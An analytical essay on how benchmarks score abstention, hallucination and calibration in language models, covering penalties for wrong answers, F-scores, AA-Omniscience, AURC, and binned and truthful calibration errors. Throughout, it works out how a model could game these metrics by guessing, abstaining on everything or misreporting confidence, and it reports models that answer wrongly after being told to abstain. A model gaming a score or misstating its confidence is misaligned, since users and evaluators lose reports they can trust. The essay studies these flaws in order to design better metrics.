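Penalties for wrong answers make mistakes in the answer key more serious. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of its questions. Suppose each error causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, and nobody knows which questions are affected. A model that is certain of the truth then gets credit 93.5% of the time. With a penalty of 9 (a 90% threshold), it should still answer, but a model that is 95% sure should abstain, because its chance of credit is only about 89%. With a penalty of 19 (a 95% threshold), even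 the model that is certain does best by abstaining from the whole test. On the virology questions, where the audit found errors in 57%, a penalty of 1 is enough to make abstaining the best choice for that model.

A lenient grader has the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a grader marks one wrong answer in ten as correct, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers rewards answering at any confidence above 44%, instead of 50%.

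### The F-score used with SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. Researchers often summarise results on it with an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, the harmonic mean is

$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+a}.$$

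The denominator is the number of questions plus the number of attempts. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator, which raises the score whenever $2p$ is above $F$. The best strategy is therefore to guess whenever confidence exceeds half the current score.

Suppose a model answers 30 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 50. Its F-score is 60/150, or 0.40, so any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right raises its expected score. If the model guesses on all 50 remaining questions with a 25% chance of being right on each, its expected totals are 42.5 correct answers and 57.5 wrong ones. The F-score rises to 0.425, while the number of errors nearly triples.

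The confidence threshold below which a model should abstain to maximise its score is never above 50%, and it rises with the model's score. A model scoring 0.90 should abstain below 45% confidence, but one scoring 0.20 should abstain only below 10%. The metric therefore rewards weaker models for guessing more. It is hard to think of a good reason to instruct a model this way, because a wrong answer does a user just as much harm when the model knows less about other topics.

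Some work on abstention still uses F-scores. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) train a "soft prompt", a short string of learned numbers placed before each question, to make two open models express uncertainty more often. The training emphasises "I don't know" at the start and gradually shifts towards factual answers, so that the models don't abstain too much. They summarise the results as a "generally superior F-score" over the prompting methods they compared it with. Counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers would be more informative for a reader who cares about errors, because more guessing can raise the F-score.

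### Hallucination rates

It may seem safer to measure hallucination directly. One common definition takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and asks on what share of them it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+a}.$$

The model with 30 correct answers, 20 errors and 50 abstentions has a rate of 20/70, or 29%. If it learns the answers to 25 of the questions on which it abstained, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 20/45, or 44%. The metric therefore fails monotonicity, because the rate gets worse even though the model's answers have only improved.

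The table compares this change with two others: guessing at 25% confidence on all 50 questions where the model abstained, and withholding 15 of the 30 correct answers.

| | Accuracy | F-score | Correct minus wrong, per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 0.40 | 10 | 29% |
| Learns 25 answers | 55% | 0.63 | 35 | 44% |
| Guesses on 50 | 42.5% | 0.425 | −15 | 100% |
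| Withholds 15 answers | 15% | 0.22 | −5 | 24% |

Of the four scores, only the hallucination rate is better for the model that withholds half of what it knows. Answering a question can never lower the rate, because a wrong answer increases the numerator and a correct one shrinks the denominator. A model therefore gets the best rate by abstaining on every question.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in 42 topics, uses nearly the same definition. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide the incorrect answers by all the answers that weren't fully correct, so partial answers ($b$ below) join the denominator:

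$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{b+i+a}.$$

The change doesn't help with monotonicity. The current version of the benchmark keeps this definition, so a model can have a very low hallucination rate even if it can answer almost no questions correctly. In June 2026, the model with the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%.

Jackson and colleagues publish the rate next to accuracy and intend it as a guide to how likely a model is to answer wrongly when it doesn't know. That use seems reasonable, but ranking models by the rate or building it into another score is much less reasonable.

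### AA-Omniscience's penalised index

The benchmark's main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect answers, as a percentage of all questions. Each incorrect answer carries a penalty of 1, so a model scores best by answering only when its confidence is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues took the general form of this score from the SimpleQA paper, which had suggested a penalty alongside its benchmark. Partial answers count for 0, the same as abstentions, so if the correct answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" scores the same as "I don't know".

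When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only 3 of the 36 models tested scored above 0, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but it could equally be a finding about the other 33 models. A user who wanted an answer only if it was more likely right than wrong would have lost nothing, on average, if those models had answered none of these questions. The accuracy ranking was quite different. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% of all the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, despite an accuracy of 36%.

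Models have improved a great deal since then. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy, so the comparison with 2025 understates the progress, if anything. A model that abstained on every question would no longer rank near the top.

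The published figures let us work out how the leading models answered. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. It abstained or answered partially on the other 10%, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and abstained or answered partially on about 37%.

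According to Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index adds accuracy, weighted at 10%, to one minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, rather than using this net score. The index therefore has the same monotonicity failure, which can be seen using Fable's figures. The benchmark currently contributes 6.8 points to Fable's index for accuracy and about 1.6 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.4 in total. Suppose Fable had also correctly answered the 10% of questions it left unanswered. Its accuracy would rise to 78%, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because all its remaining responses would be wrong. The contribution would fall to 7.8.

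The same combination has an odd best response. If a model has accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$, one more answer raises the expected contribution only when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+2(1-A)-H}.$$

For a model that has abstained on everything so far, the threshold is 33%. For Carbon it is about 58%, and for Fable it is around 100%, so even an answer Fable is certain of adds almost nothing to its score. The F-score encourages weak models to guess, and this combination discourages strong models from answering. Using the net score in the index would remove both problems.

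### Whether models abstain when told to

A metric can reward abstention only if models can abstain when they don't know the answer. In a discouraging example from 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Models taking the AA-Omniscience test are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. In Jackson and colleagues' original test of 36 models, all but one still attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none answered more than 39% correctly.

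*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) found something similar in a newer model. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off and no documents to consult, was given 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and instructions that allowed it to decline. It abstained on 16% of the questions and answered 34% of the rest correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, it scores −1.93 points per question, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

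Training may be partly responsible. Ravikumar cites an experiment over 20 datasets in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. The experiment compared only two pairs of models, but the result would be expected if the training rewarded correct answers and gave nothing for declining to answer. In another experiment Ravikumar describes, training on school mathematics problems made a model more likely to call software tools it didn't have.

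Models still seem able to learn to abstain. By November 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. A year earlier, Jackson and colleagues had singled out Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a rate of 26%, as more reliable than similarly accurate models. The new questions may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

These tests all use a verbal request such as "only if confident", which doesn't specify whether a model should answer when it is 60% confident. A model that applied a 90% threshold would lose points on AA-Omniscience, where the penalty implies a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues suggest a stricter test, called behavioural calibration: ask the same questions under several stated thresholds and compare the correct answers and errors at each. A model that follows the directive should answer fewer questions as the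 threshold rises, and at 90% at least nine in ten of its answers should be right. A model that gives the same answers at every threshold hasn't responded to the penalty, whatever its score.

### Which penalty to choose

One objection is that any particular $k$ is arbitrary. A wrong answer about a film's release date does little harm, while a wrong answer about a drug dose may do a lot, and the designer of a general benchmark can't know which kind of user will rely on the model. Kalai and colleagues accept this and agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but they consider such a penalty impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the user.

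They answer that an arbitrary threshold does little harm if the test states it openly. A model with well-calibrated confidence can adapt to a threshold of 50% on one question and 90% on the next, so a single model can be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, each model needs a level of caution set in advance, and the best score goes to the model whose level happens to suit the penalty, so developers would have good reason to complain about the choice of threshold.

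This seems right, but stating the threshold changes what the test measures. Most users never tell a chatbot how confident it must be to answer. Do Rosario and colleagues deliberately withheld their penalty of 4 from the systems they tested, because they wanted to know how commercial products behave as sold. Stating the penalty would defeat that purpose, so the objection still applies.

Going back to plain accuracy would not avoid a judgement about harm. Plain accuracy is the penalised score with $k=0$, which counts a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know". Few people would choose that value for a medical assistant.

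It also helps to check whether the choice matters in a given case. If one system has $c_1$ correct and $i_1$ wrong answers and another has $c_2$ and $i_2$, their penalised scores are equal at

$$k=\frac{c_1-c_2}{i_1-i_2}.$$

If one system has both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it scores higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable has more of both than Carbon, so their ranking depends on the penalty. Their scores cross at a penalty of roughly 0.5, so Fable is better for someone who would accept an answer with less than about a one-in-three chance of being right, and Carbon is better for anyone more cautious. At a penalty of 4, Carbon scores about 40 points and Fable scores about −20, which is lower than the 0 it would get by never answering.

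Do Rosario and colleagues checked three commercial products this way, all of which search a set of documents before answering. Google's Gemini system had the highest accuracy at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI's at 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai's at 86.6%. All three researchers work at CustomGPT.ai. But OpenAI's system came first under every penalty from 1 to 9, which suggests that the choice of $k$ doesn't affect which system ranks first.

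That result depends on an extra rule. The documents didn't contain the answer to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted any answer to these as an error, even a correct one. Gemini's system answered them 98% of the time and OpenAI's 22%. Without this rule, Gemini's system would lead at a penalty of 1, by about 0.94 to 0.93, and OpenAI's would overtake it only at a penalty of about 2. The rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own files. But "answer only from the documents" is a different instruction from "answer only if you are 80% sure", and a reader who cares only about the second should leave the rule out.

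Readers can redo these calculations because the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are available or can be worked out. A leaderboard that publishes all three lets readers apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

### Averaging over thresholds

If a system gives a confidence with each answer, evaluators can average over all confidence thresholds instead of choosing one. Researchers who study classifiers that can abstain on difficult cases have done this for years, most often with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of questions on which the system's answer is accepted, starting with its most confident answers. Risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

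Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC isn't monotone. They require a score to improve whenever a system gets more answers right or ranks its right answers above its wrong ones more reliably, with the other held fixed. AURC does meet the simpler requirement that correcting one error, with every confidence unchanged, improves the score.

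A small example shows the failure. Two systems answer nine questions, and each lists its answers from most to least confident:

| | Errors | Right answer ranked above wrong one | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4th, 5th and 6th | half of all pairs | 0.254 | 0.185 |
| System B | 1st and 9th | half of all pairs | 0.327 | 0.123 |

B makes fewer errors and ranks its answers equally well, but has the worse AURC because its most confident answer is wrong. At the lowest coverage, that is the only answer accepted, so the risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and so on as more answers are accepted. Over the whole curve, this mistake adds about 25 times as much to the AURC as the one ranked last.

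The fix is to divide the number of accepted errors by the total number of questions instead of the number accepted. Traub and colleagues call this the generalised risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. AUGRC can be read as the average chance that a question produces an error the system fails to catch. In the example, the mistake in first place now counts 9 times as much as the one in last place, and B ranks higher. When they compared 13 ways of assigning confidence on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the rankings substantially on five. They also found a more obvious fault in F1-AUC, another metric in use, which falls as accuracy rises above about 56%.

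A system gets its best score on both AURC and AUGRC by ranking its answers by their probability of being right, because both metrics penalise an error more the higher it is on the list. The choice between them therefore affects only how imperfect systems compare. Someone who plans to act on only the few most confident answers might reasonably prefer AURC, which gives more weight to mistakes at the top than AUGRC does.

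Since only the order of the confidences matters, neither metric measures whether they are accurate. A system that reports 99% for its good answers and 98% for its wild guesses can get the best possible value, even though a user who followed the rule "accept anything above 90%" would accept every guess. The objection about arbitrary penalties also still applies to averaging, because it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, from accepting a single answer to accepting them all. A hospital that needs answers to 95% of its questions has no reason to care how a system would perform at 10%.

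## Calibration error and the choice of bins

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and so on at every level of confidence. Anyone who follows a rule such as "accept an answer only if the model is at least 80% sure" relies on calibration. Calibration error, unlike AURC and AUGRC, is meant to measure calibration directly.

The usual version is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes. The calculation has four steps:

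1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and put each answer in the bin that contains its stated confidence.
2. In each bin, find the share of answers that are right and the average confidence.
3. Take the gap between the two, ignoring its sign.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$, this gives

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

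Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. One bin has 40 answers with an average confidence of 65%, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The other has 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 54 of them (90%) are right. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

The *Calibration error* page in the documentation for TorchMetrics, a software library, lists two variants of the metric. One is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. The other, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the average squared gap, here 0.074. The library uses 15 bins of equal width by default, but some researchers use bins that each hold the same number of answers.

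Very narrow and very wide bins can both distort ECE. If every answer has its own bin, each bin's accuracy is 0 or 1, so an honest forecaster whose probabilities all lie between 1/3 and 2/3 has an ECE of at least 1/3. With a single bin, errors can cancel. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), every event has a 50% chance, but the forecaster says 25% half the time and 75% the other half. Every report is off by 25 percentage points, yet the expected gap with one bin is 0.

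### The version in Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam ask each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports the RMS calibration error, calculated with code from an earlier paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The only detail added on the leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, is that the code runs with its default settings. *AugMix* (2019), another paper led by Hendrycks, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, so the benchmark's 2,500 questions probably fall into 25 bins.

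Other researchers have used different bins. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proving, follows the exam's method with 40 answers per bin, and *AssertBench* (2025) uses a similar routine with 50. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exam's metric as having 20 bins of equal width. The choice of bins changes the best response, as the worked example below shows.

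In late November 2026, Scale Labs' top entry had a calibration error of 39%. The table compares it with some earlier results. The names for the two results dated May 2026 come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which takes its figures from Scale AI.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at the benchmark's launch | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1, at the benchmark's launch | 8.0% | 83% |
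| o3, April 2025 | 20.3% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |
| Second-highest accuracy, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |
| Highest accuracy, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |

The very high errors at launch partly reflect how the organisers chose the questions. They kept questions that several leading models had got wrong (or, for multiple choice, had answered no better than by guessing). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. On a test made up of those 100 questions, its accuracy is 0% and its calibration error is 90%. This selection mostly affects the models used for filtering and similar ones, so it probably explains less of the errors in 2026.

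Faulty answer keys also add to the error. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the questions and answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% on the full set and from 63% to 28% on the revised questions alone.

### What the exam's calibration error measures

Much of a high calibration error on this exam is the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. The RMS error can't be smaller than that gap, and the ECE equals it when every bin errs in the same direction. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, point out that most models score low on the exam, so they can reduce the error just by stating lower confidence on average.

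They investigated o3 because its calibration error was much lower than its predecessors'. o3's average confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1. They then replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, leaving the answers unchanged. With random confidences, o3's calibration error was 36%, not significantly worse than the 34% with its original confidences. For o1, random confidences cut the error from 83% to 45%. In November 2026, o3 still had the second-lowest calibration error on the leaderboard.

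(The published figures don't quite fit the published formula. With o1's average confidence of 93% and accuracy of 8%, its RMS error should be at least 85%, rather than 83%. The errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also about two points too low, which is more than rounding explains. Either the code departs from the formula, perhaps by leaving out a bin, or the averages cover different sets of answers.)

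A model's calibration error also depends on the difficulty of the questions. Han and colleagues gave the same models GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models almost always solve. On this test, o1 was right 96% of the time with an average confidence of 100%, and its calibration error was 4%. o3 was about as accurate, but its average confidence was 84% and its error was 24%. A ranking by calibration error would put o1 well ahead on the easy test and far behind on the hard one, mostly because o1 reports nearly full confidence on everything. Asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced its error on the easy test to 9% without changing its accuracy.

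Kalai and colleagues object to treating this metric as a measure of hallucination, and give two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%. The first model gets the best possible score despite being useless, so readers need to see accuracy beside the metric to detect the problem.

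A less absurd strategy is to state the same confidence every time. If that confidence equals the model's overall accuracy, the model is calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

### Why pooling pays

One might expect honest, varied confidences to score at least as well as a constant. On a finite test they usually score worse.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 500 of them and a 60% chance on the other 500. If it reports the correct probability for each question, its answers fall into two bins. By chance, its accuracy will typically differ from 90% by about 1.1 percentage points in the first bin and from 60% by about 1.7 in the second. Its expected ECE is therefore about 0.014, although the probabilities it reports are exactly right.

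If the model assigns 75% confidence to every answer, all its answers fall into one bin, and the accuracy in that bin typically differs from 75% by about 1.0 percentage point. Its expected ECE is therefore 0.010, so it looks better calibrated.

Pooling can lower the ECE because chance deviations in the two groups can cancel. If the model's accuracy is 1 point above its honest confidence in the first group and 2 points below it in the second, honest reports have an ECE of 1.5% and pooled reports have one of 0.5%. If both deviations are in the same direction, the two ECEs are equal. Pooling therefore never raises the ECE here, and it lowers it about half the time.

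The pooled reports are much less useful. Their expected Brier penalty is 0.1875, compared with 0.165 for honest ones. Someone who gains one point from a right answer and loses four from a wrong one would accept answers only at 80% confidence or above. With honest reports, they would accept 500 answers and expect to gain 500 × (0.9 − 4 × 0.1) = 250 points, whereas with pooled reports they would accept none and gain nothing.

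A measure is truthful if honest reports minimise its expected value on a sample. This is propriety applied to the whole set of reports at once. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) introduced it for calibration in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show that replacing every report in a list with the list's average never raises the ECE, its binned and squared versions, or the main alternatives that use no bins. This holds for any list of reports and any set of outcomes.

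Hartline and colleagues say this of all calibration measures known before theirs, which seems slightly too broad. Haghtalab and colleagues had already proposed one that averages a calibration error over random subsets of the questions. A forecaster who knows every outcome for certain scores 0 by reporting honestly, but not by always reporting 50%. This measure isn't exactly truthful either, but they prove that honest reporting always scores within a constant factor of the best possible score.

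The penalty for honesty grows with the number of bins, so it can be much larger than the 0.4 points gained by pooling. Suppose the 1,000 questions have slightly different probabilities, all close to 75%, and the model reports them exactly. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, its expected ECE is about 0.011 with one bin, 0.035 with ten and 0.11 with a hundred. A developer who compared this model with one that always says 75% could see a difference of several points caused entirely by noise.

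### Squared errors without the division

Hartline and colleagues' repair is surprisingly simple. In each bin, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the total. Then add the squares and divide by the square of the number of questions:

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_b\Bigl(\sum_{t\in b}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $T$ is the number of questions, $r_t$ is the report on question $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The ordinary squared calibration error also divides each bin's square by the size of the bin, and leaving out that division makes the measure truthful.

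To see why, let $p_t$ be the true probability. If outcomes are independent, the expected square for one bin is

$$\Bigl(\sum_{t\in b}(r_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in b}p_t(1-p_t).$$

The first term comes from misreporting and is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is sampling noise. Each question is in exactly one bin, so the noise terms add up to the same total however the reports divide the questions among bins. A forecaster therefore can't reduce the noise by pooling, and misreporting can only add to the first term. Under the ordinary formula, noise counts for less in a large bin, so merging bins improves the score.

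In the worked example, the new measure has an expected value of 0.000165 for both sets of reports, so pooling no longer improves the score, but the sharper forecasts don't improve it either.

That tie depends on there being exactly 500 questions of each kind. If the questions are instead drawn at random from a large collection with equal numbers of both kinds, the mix varies, which adds noise to the pooled forecaster's error. Its expected error is then 0.0001875, while the honest forecaster's remains 0.000165. These are their Brier penalties divided by 1,000. The honest forecaster therefore has an advantage in this setting, but the measure varies between samples by several times that advantage.

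Truthfulness alone doesn't make a good calibration measure. With everything in a single bin, the squared error is truthful but misses the forecaster who says 25% and 75% when every chance is 50%. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It splits the reports at a threshold $q$, calculates the squared error with the two resulting bins, and averages over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

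$$\text{ATB}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{T^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right]dq.$$

For that forecaster, half the possible thresholds lie between 25% and 75% and separate the two kinds of report. The squared error at each of these thresholds is about 1/32, so on a large sample the ATB is about 1/64. The measure also has no bin count for a developer to tune. It changes smoothly with the reports, whereas a binned ECE can jump when a report crosses a bin boundary by moving from 0.799 to 0.801.

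Giving every bin the same number of answers also makes the measure truthful. Dividing by bin size then has the same effect in every bin, so it can't reward pooling. If Humanity's Last Exam does use 25 bins of 100, its measure is already truthful, except for a slight deviation caused by the square root it takes at the end. With 20 bins of equal width, it would not be truthful. The table compares the versions on the worked example, assuming for the bins of 100 that tied reports fall into bins at random.

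| Expected score | Honest reports | 75% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, equal-width bins | 0.0141 | 0.0102 |
| Squared RMS error, equal-width bins | 0.00033 | 0.00017 |
| Squared RMS error, bins of 100 | 0.00165 | 0.00185 |
| ATB | 0.000165 | 0.000165 |
| Brier penalty | 0.1650 | 0.1875 |

So the same metric can reward pooling or penalise it, depending on a setting that benchmark reports often leave out.

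### When the number of bins changes the ranking

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that the choice of bins can reverse a comparison between real systems. They trained a small image classifier on different parts of CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, saved versions of it at several stages, and adjusted each version's confidences on separate data. Whether the better predictors also appeared better calibrated depended on the number of bins, with 5 bins giving the opposite trend to 2,000. Under their truthful measures, the trend was the same regardless of the number of bins.

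With 2,000 bins, each bin held very few images, so the ordinary error was mostly noise. This noise depends on the classifier's predictions as well as the number of bins, and it can outweigh real differences in calibration. Lu and colleagues prove that a truthful measure compares calibrated forecasts more sensibly, in that a forecast carrying at least as much information as another for every possible decision has an expected error that is no larger.

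The choice of bins often doesn't affect the ranking, though. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests two ways of adjusting the confidences of a model called Laya. Under all five binning rules, the first adjustment had the lowest calibration error (0.065 to 0.091), followed by the second (0.096 to 0.116) and then the original confidences (0.133 to 0.156).

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), an independent study of the same model, reports an ECE of 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and with bins containing equal numbers of predictions. The choice of bins made no difference because Laya was underconfident in every bin, so the ECE always equalled the gap between its average confidence (55%) and its accuracy (77%).

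The ECE ignores the sign of the error, so it doesn't show that the error was underconfidence. The direction matters to users because an underconfident model sends too many cases to a human for review, which wastes money, while an overconfident one lets mistakes through. Publishing average confidence next to accuracy would show whether a model is underconfident or overconfident.

These results suggest recalculating the calibration error with several binning rules to see whether the models' ranking holds. A ranking that changes with the bins is a poor basis for choosing a model. Even a stable ranking doesn't prove truthfulness, since a model that always reports the same confidence can rank first under all of the rules.

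### When the model also chooses the answer

The proof of truthfulness assumes that the questions are fixed. But for a language model or an image classifier, the event is that the model's answer is right, and the model affects the probability of that event by choosing the answer.

Suppose a classifier correctly estimates that three categories have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If it predicts the most likely one with 50% confidence, the noise term for this item is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 (before dividing by $T^2$). If it instead reports probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, it predicts the second category with 40% confidence, and the noise term falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Its confidence is accurate in both cases, so even the squared error without the division rewards it for predicting a less likely category.

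Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of items. The expected contribution of an answer with probability $p$ of being right becomes

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)=1-p^2,$$

which is lowest for the most likely answer. In the example, naming the best category now costs 0.75 and naming the second costs 0.84. This is the same repair as the reward for correctness in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

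The correction is tiny on a large test, because Lu and colleagues want a calibrated model's error to approach zero. On 2,500 questions it adds at most 0.0004, so a model that answered every question with nonsense at 0% confidence would have a corrected error of 0.0004. A model with an RMS calibration error of 39%, like the leader on Humanity's Last Exam, would have a corrected error of about 0.006. With the correction, an honest, calibrated model scores better than the nonsense model, but the nonsense model still scores better than any model with substantial miscalibration.

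### When outcomes arrive one at a time

In an ordinary benchmark, a model submits all its answers before it receives any feedback on them. A system forecasting elections or share prices receives the outcomes of earlier forecasts before it makes later ones, which gives it another way to look calibrated.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence built from blocks of three events: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin usually won't land heads exactly half the time, so the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin, but then says 50% for the impossible event after heads and for the certain event after tails. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts come true, so its ECE is 0, but its Brier penalty is twice the honest forecaster's.

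The squared error without the division doesn't prevent this. Its proof requires the bins to be independent of the outcomes, but here the forecaster chooses reports, and therefore bins, after seeing earlier outcomes.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no calibration measure for forecasts made in sequence can be exactly truthful, complete and sound at once, even when the outcomes are independent. A measure is complete if a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's doesn't. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecast of a fair coin always has a penalty of 0.25.

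The simplest case is a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose the first 50 events are fair coin flips landing heads and the next 50 are certain to happen. Very rarely, all 50 flips come up tails. An honest forecaster has then given a 50% chance to 50 events that never happened, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% for the certain events, exactly half of the events forecast at 50% happen. If the sample is large enough, a complete and sound measure must assign that record a lower error than the honest one. A forecaster who lies only in this situation therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

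For measures that depend on order, Gokul and colleagues turn a miscalibrated record into a calibrated one, one step at a time. The error must decrease at some step, and they construct a sequence of events in which the honest report at that step has the higher error.

This is probably not a serious obstacle in practice. Fifty tails in a row has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, and the gain the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures under which honesty is very nearly optimal. They subtract an allowance for sampling noise from an existing calibration measure, then add a small amount of squared error. The ordinary ECE can be manipulated for a much larger gain without any rare event, so anyone scoring forecasts in sequence still has good reason to avoid it.

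Rewarding honesty is harder if the measure must also protect people who act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) consider measures that limit how much anyone can lose by taking the forecasts at face value, compared with always acting on the overall base rate. They prove that a complete measure with this guarantee can penalise honesty heavily in some sequences. However, those sequences need precisely arranged probabilities. When the probabilities vary slightly at random, most of the difficulty disappears, and they give a measure that is then approximately truthful.

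### Choosing what to publish

The Brier score includes calibration, and one can separate it out. If every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(r_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+a(1-a)-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}},$$

where $r_b$ is the confidence in bin $b$, $a_b$ the accuracy there and $a$ the overall accuracy. The calibration term is the squared RMS calibration error. Resolution measures how well the confidences separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. The middle term depends only on overall accuracy.

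The table applies this to the worked example and adds an overconfident model. It ignores sampling noise, and the middle term is always 0.1875.

| Reports on the 90% and 60% questions | Calibration | Resolution | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 |
| 75% and 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 100% and 80% | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | 0.1900 |

The Brier score alone ranks the constant report above the overconfident one, which is the right order for someone who has to use the confidences as they stand. But the overconfident model's confidences carry more information about which answers are correct, and a developer with enough past data could fix them by relabelling 100% as 90% and 80% as 60%. Relabelling can't add that information to the constant report. Publishing the calibration and resolution terms lets a reader see this difference.

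Ranking or training models on the calibration term alone would be a mistake because, as with any binned calibration error, pooling reports can lower it on a finite sample. In the worked example, its expected value is 0.00033 for honest reports and half that for pooled ones. Pooling worsens the full Brier score, because the loss of resolution is much larger than the reduction in the calibration term.

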